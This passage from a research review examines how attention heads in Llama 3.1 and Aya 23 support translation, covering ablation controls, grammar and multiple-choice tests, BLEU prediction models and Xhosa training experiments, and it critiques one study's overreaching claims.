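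Brinton and colleagues did this at the last token before the answer, for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and Aya 23 models. They covered all 56 translation directions among English, Spanish, German, French, Turkish, Arabic, Hindi and Hebrew, with 100 sentence pairs per direction. Neither language is English in 42 of these directions, which fills a gap in Lasnier and colleagues' search.

As a control, they swapped one wrong source sentence for another, so that r was never the right translation. In Llama, the average effect of a head was 3.0 times as large in the real test as in this control, and 5.2 times as large for the top ten heads. The ratios for Aya were 2.5 and 4.3. They also tested prompts where the right answer was a copy of the source sentence. The strongest Llama head had an effect of 1.08 for translation, 0.20 in the control and 0.14 for copying. These heads therefore don't just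 respond to a change of text or copy the source sentence.

The heads were also stable across languages. Nine of the top ten Llama heads ranked among the top 30 in all 56 directions, and the other did so in 55. A given head tended to favour either right or wrong translations regardless of the languages involved.

### Testing the heads on other tasks

For each target language, Brinton and colleagues selected the ten heads that most favoured the right translation and replaced their outputs with averages over translation prompts. BLEU fell in all eight target languages in both models, by about twice as much as when they removed ten random heads from the same layers. This control is stricter than the one Lasnier and colleagues used, and it shows that removing almost any ten heads from these layers does about half as much damage.

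Brinton and colleagues then removed the same heads while the model answered multiple-choice questions from Global MMLU, a version of MMLU in many languages. The model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one weakened more than it did when they removed random heads. They take this as preliminary evidence that the heads are also used outside translation.

The averages they inserted might explain part of this result, because they came from translation prompts. The multiple-choice runs therefore received whatever these heads usually output during translation, which could act like a weak steering vector and interfere with answering the question. Averages from random heads would carry less information about translation and so interfere less. Using averages from multiple-choice prompts with different questions would avoid the problem.

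It is also unclear how many answers changed, because a preference can weaken without reversing. When Laiyk and colleagues removed a translation vector's direction from the residual stream, accuracy on general benchmarks barely changed.

The evidence from grammar is weaker. Brinton and colleagues used MultiBLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. They measured how much higher a log-probability the model assigned to the grammatical sentence. Without ablation, the average difference was 8.64 for Llama and 7.08 for Aya.

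| Heads removed | Change for Llama 3.1 | Change for Aya 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten that favour the right translation | −0.092 | −0.026 |
| Ten random heads from the same layers as these | −0.069 | −0.045 |
| Ten that favour the wrong translation | +0.179 | +0.072 |
| Ten random heads from the same layers as these | −0.006 | −0.024 |

Removing the heads that favour the right translation had about as much effect as removing random heads, and less in Aya. Brinton and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, but argue that the preference fell in all eight languages in both models, which suggests shared use. However, removing random heads also lowered the preference in seven of the eight languages in each model. Their claim in the main text that the most influential translation heads "strongly mediate" grammatical output goes well beyond these results.

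Removing the heads that favour the wrong translation strengthened the preference for grammatical sentences in every language, while removing random heads had mixed effects. The heads that favour the wrong translation may generally reduce the model's confidence in its preferred output, like the late feed-forward blocks that McGrath and colleagues studied. If so, removing them would strengthen many preferences at once, and the result would not show that translation and grammar share a representation of meaning. This is a guess, but testing the heads on other kinds of prediction would be an easy way to check it.

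### Predicting translation from single languages

If a model has no special mechanism for each language pair, its ability in the two languages separately should predict how well it translates between them. Brinton and colleagues tested this on 18 languages by fitting

BLEU = b₀ + b₁ × (ability in the source language) + b₂ × (ability in the target language)

With Global MMLU accuracy as the measure of ability, this formula explained 74% of the variation in BLEU for Llama and 51% for Aya. With grammar test accuracy, it explained only 29% for Llama and 24% for Aya, partly because many languages scored close to the maximum. Adding a term that multiplied the two abilities barely improved the predictions.

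The multiplied term is a poor test for special mechanisms, however, because it still uses only the two separate abilities. It can't detect that a model is unusually good at Spanish–Portuguese, for example. A second analysis, on 24 languages, is more informative. It gives each language one number as a source and another as a target, estimated from the translation scores themselves:

BLEU ≈ overall average + source effect + target effect

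Suppose the overall average score is 20, French adds 1 as a source, and Turkish subtracts 8 as a target. The predicted score for translating French into Turkish is then 13, and an actual score of 18 would suggest that something about this pair helps the model. Predictions of this kind explained 93% of the variation in scores for Llama and 88% for Aya, so little was left for particular pairs to explain.

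This is good evidence against a separate mechanism for each language pair, but not against a mechanism for translation in general. A set of heads that served every pair equally well would produce the same pattern, and the heads Lasnier and colleagues found are largely the same across directions. The target language also mattered much more than the source. Brinton and colleagues suggest that writing a language is harder for a model than reading it, but note that BLEU itself could cause the difference because it counts matching words in the output.

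### Learning Xhosa without translations

Brinton and colleagues also trained models on Xhosa, a South African language that the models had seen little of. One training text was 80% Xhosa and 20% English, French and German, with no translations. The other consisted of matched Xhosa and English sentences. Each text had 100 million tokens. The researchers tested the models with example translations in the prompt. The table gives BLEU scores.

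| | Before training | Separate texts | Matched translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xhosa–English, Llama 3.1 (8B) | 16.84 | 24.81 | 24.88 |
| Xhosa–English, Tiny Aya (3B) | 23.46 | 26.64 | 27.80 |
| English–Xhosa, Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1.39 | 2.49 | 4.25 |
| English–Xhosa, Tiny Aya (3B) | 2.47 | 4.00 | 3.79 |

For translation into English, separate texts gave Llama 99% of the improvement that matched translations did, and Tiny Aya 73%. The models apparently already had the ability to translate, but needed to learn more Xhosa to use it. This fits the earlier finding that Gemma-3-12B uses mostly its usual heads for Wolof, even though it translates Wolof poorly.

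The results were weaker for translation into Xhosa, where Llama got only 38% of the improvement from separate texts. Every score was below 5 BLEU, so neither kind of training taught the models to write good Xhosa. The comparison may also favour the separate texts, because the matched translations included English and so probably contained less Xhosa in the same number of tokens. Similar training on German and Thai, which Llama already translated well, brought no consistent improvement.

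Brinton and colleagues say that translated text in the original training data may be necessary for the shared representations to develop, so they don't claim that a model could learn to translate without seeing translations. They also accept that models probably combine several mechanisms, including some specific to translation. They acknowledge that they studied only a small number of models and language pairs, and that their search examined heads at only one token position.

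### Specialised heads and shared machinery

The head lists may differ because each search changes a different part of the prompt. A search can detect only heads whose output depends on the part that changes.

| Search | Difference between the prompts | What the heads should carry |
|---|---|---|
| Lasnier and colleagues, language heads | Language of the example answers | Target language |
| Lasnier and colleagues, translation heads | Whether the example answers match their sources | Requirement to keep the meaning |
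| Wang and colleagues | Whether the example answers match their sources | Requirement to keep the meaning |
| Zhang and colleagues | Name of the target language or wording of the request | Request to translate a word |
| Brinton and colleagues | Sentence to be translated | Content of that sentence |

This explanation is an inference from the methods, and running all the searches on one model would test it. It follows most clearly from Brinton and colleagues' formula. A head that carries only the request to translate into French should have much the same output whichever sentence the prompt contains. The difference in the formula, and therefore the head's score, is then close to zero, even if translation fails without the head. Lasnier and colleagues' search instead misses heads that carry only the content of the source sentence.

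Brinton and colleagues' results on multiple-choice questions therefore provide little evidence about the language heads and translation heads. A model has to take in the content of a text to answer a question about it, so we would expect the heads that carry content to affect both question answering and translation. Heads that carry the request to translate are less likely to matter for a multiple-choice test.

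The two views are compatible if a few heads signal that the task is translation and the model then translates using features it also uses for other text. This would explain why a small vector can replace an instruction without containing any vocabulary, and why training on Xhosa alone improves translation from Xhosa. The evidence for shared features is fairly good, though it comes more from the BLEU predictions and the training experiment than from the ablations. It is much less certain how specialised those few heads are.

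*Focusing on Language*, a paper on multilingual processing in general, suggests a way to check whether the language heads have a role beyond translation. It reports that some heads matter for particular languages and others for many. Lasnier and colleagues also searched one of its models, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, so the two sets of heads could be compared. If the heads that matter for particular languages were mostly the same as the language heads, the language heads would probably help the model write in a language even when it isn't translating.
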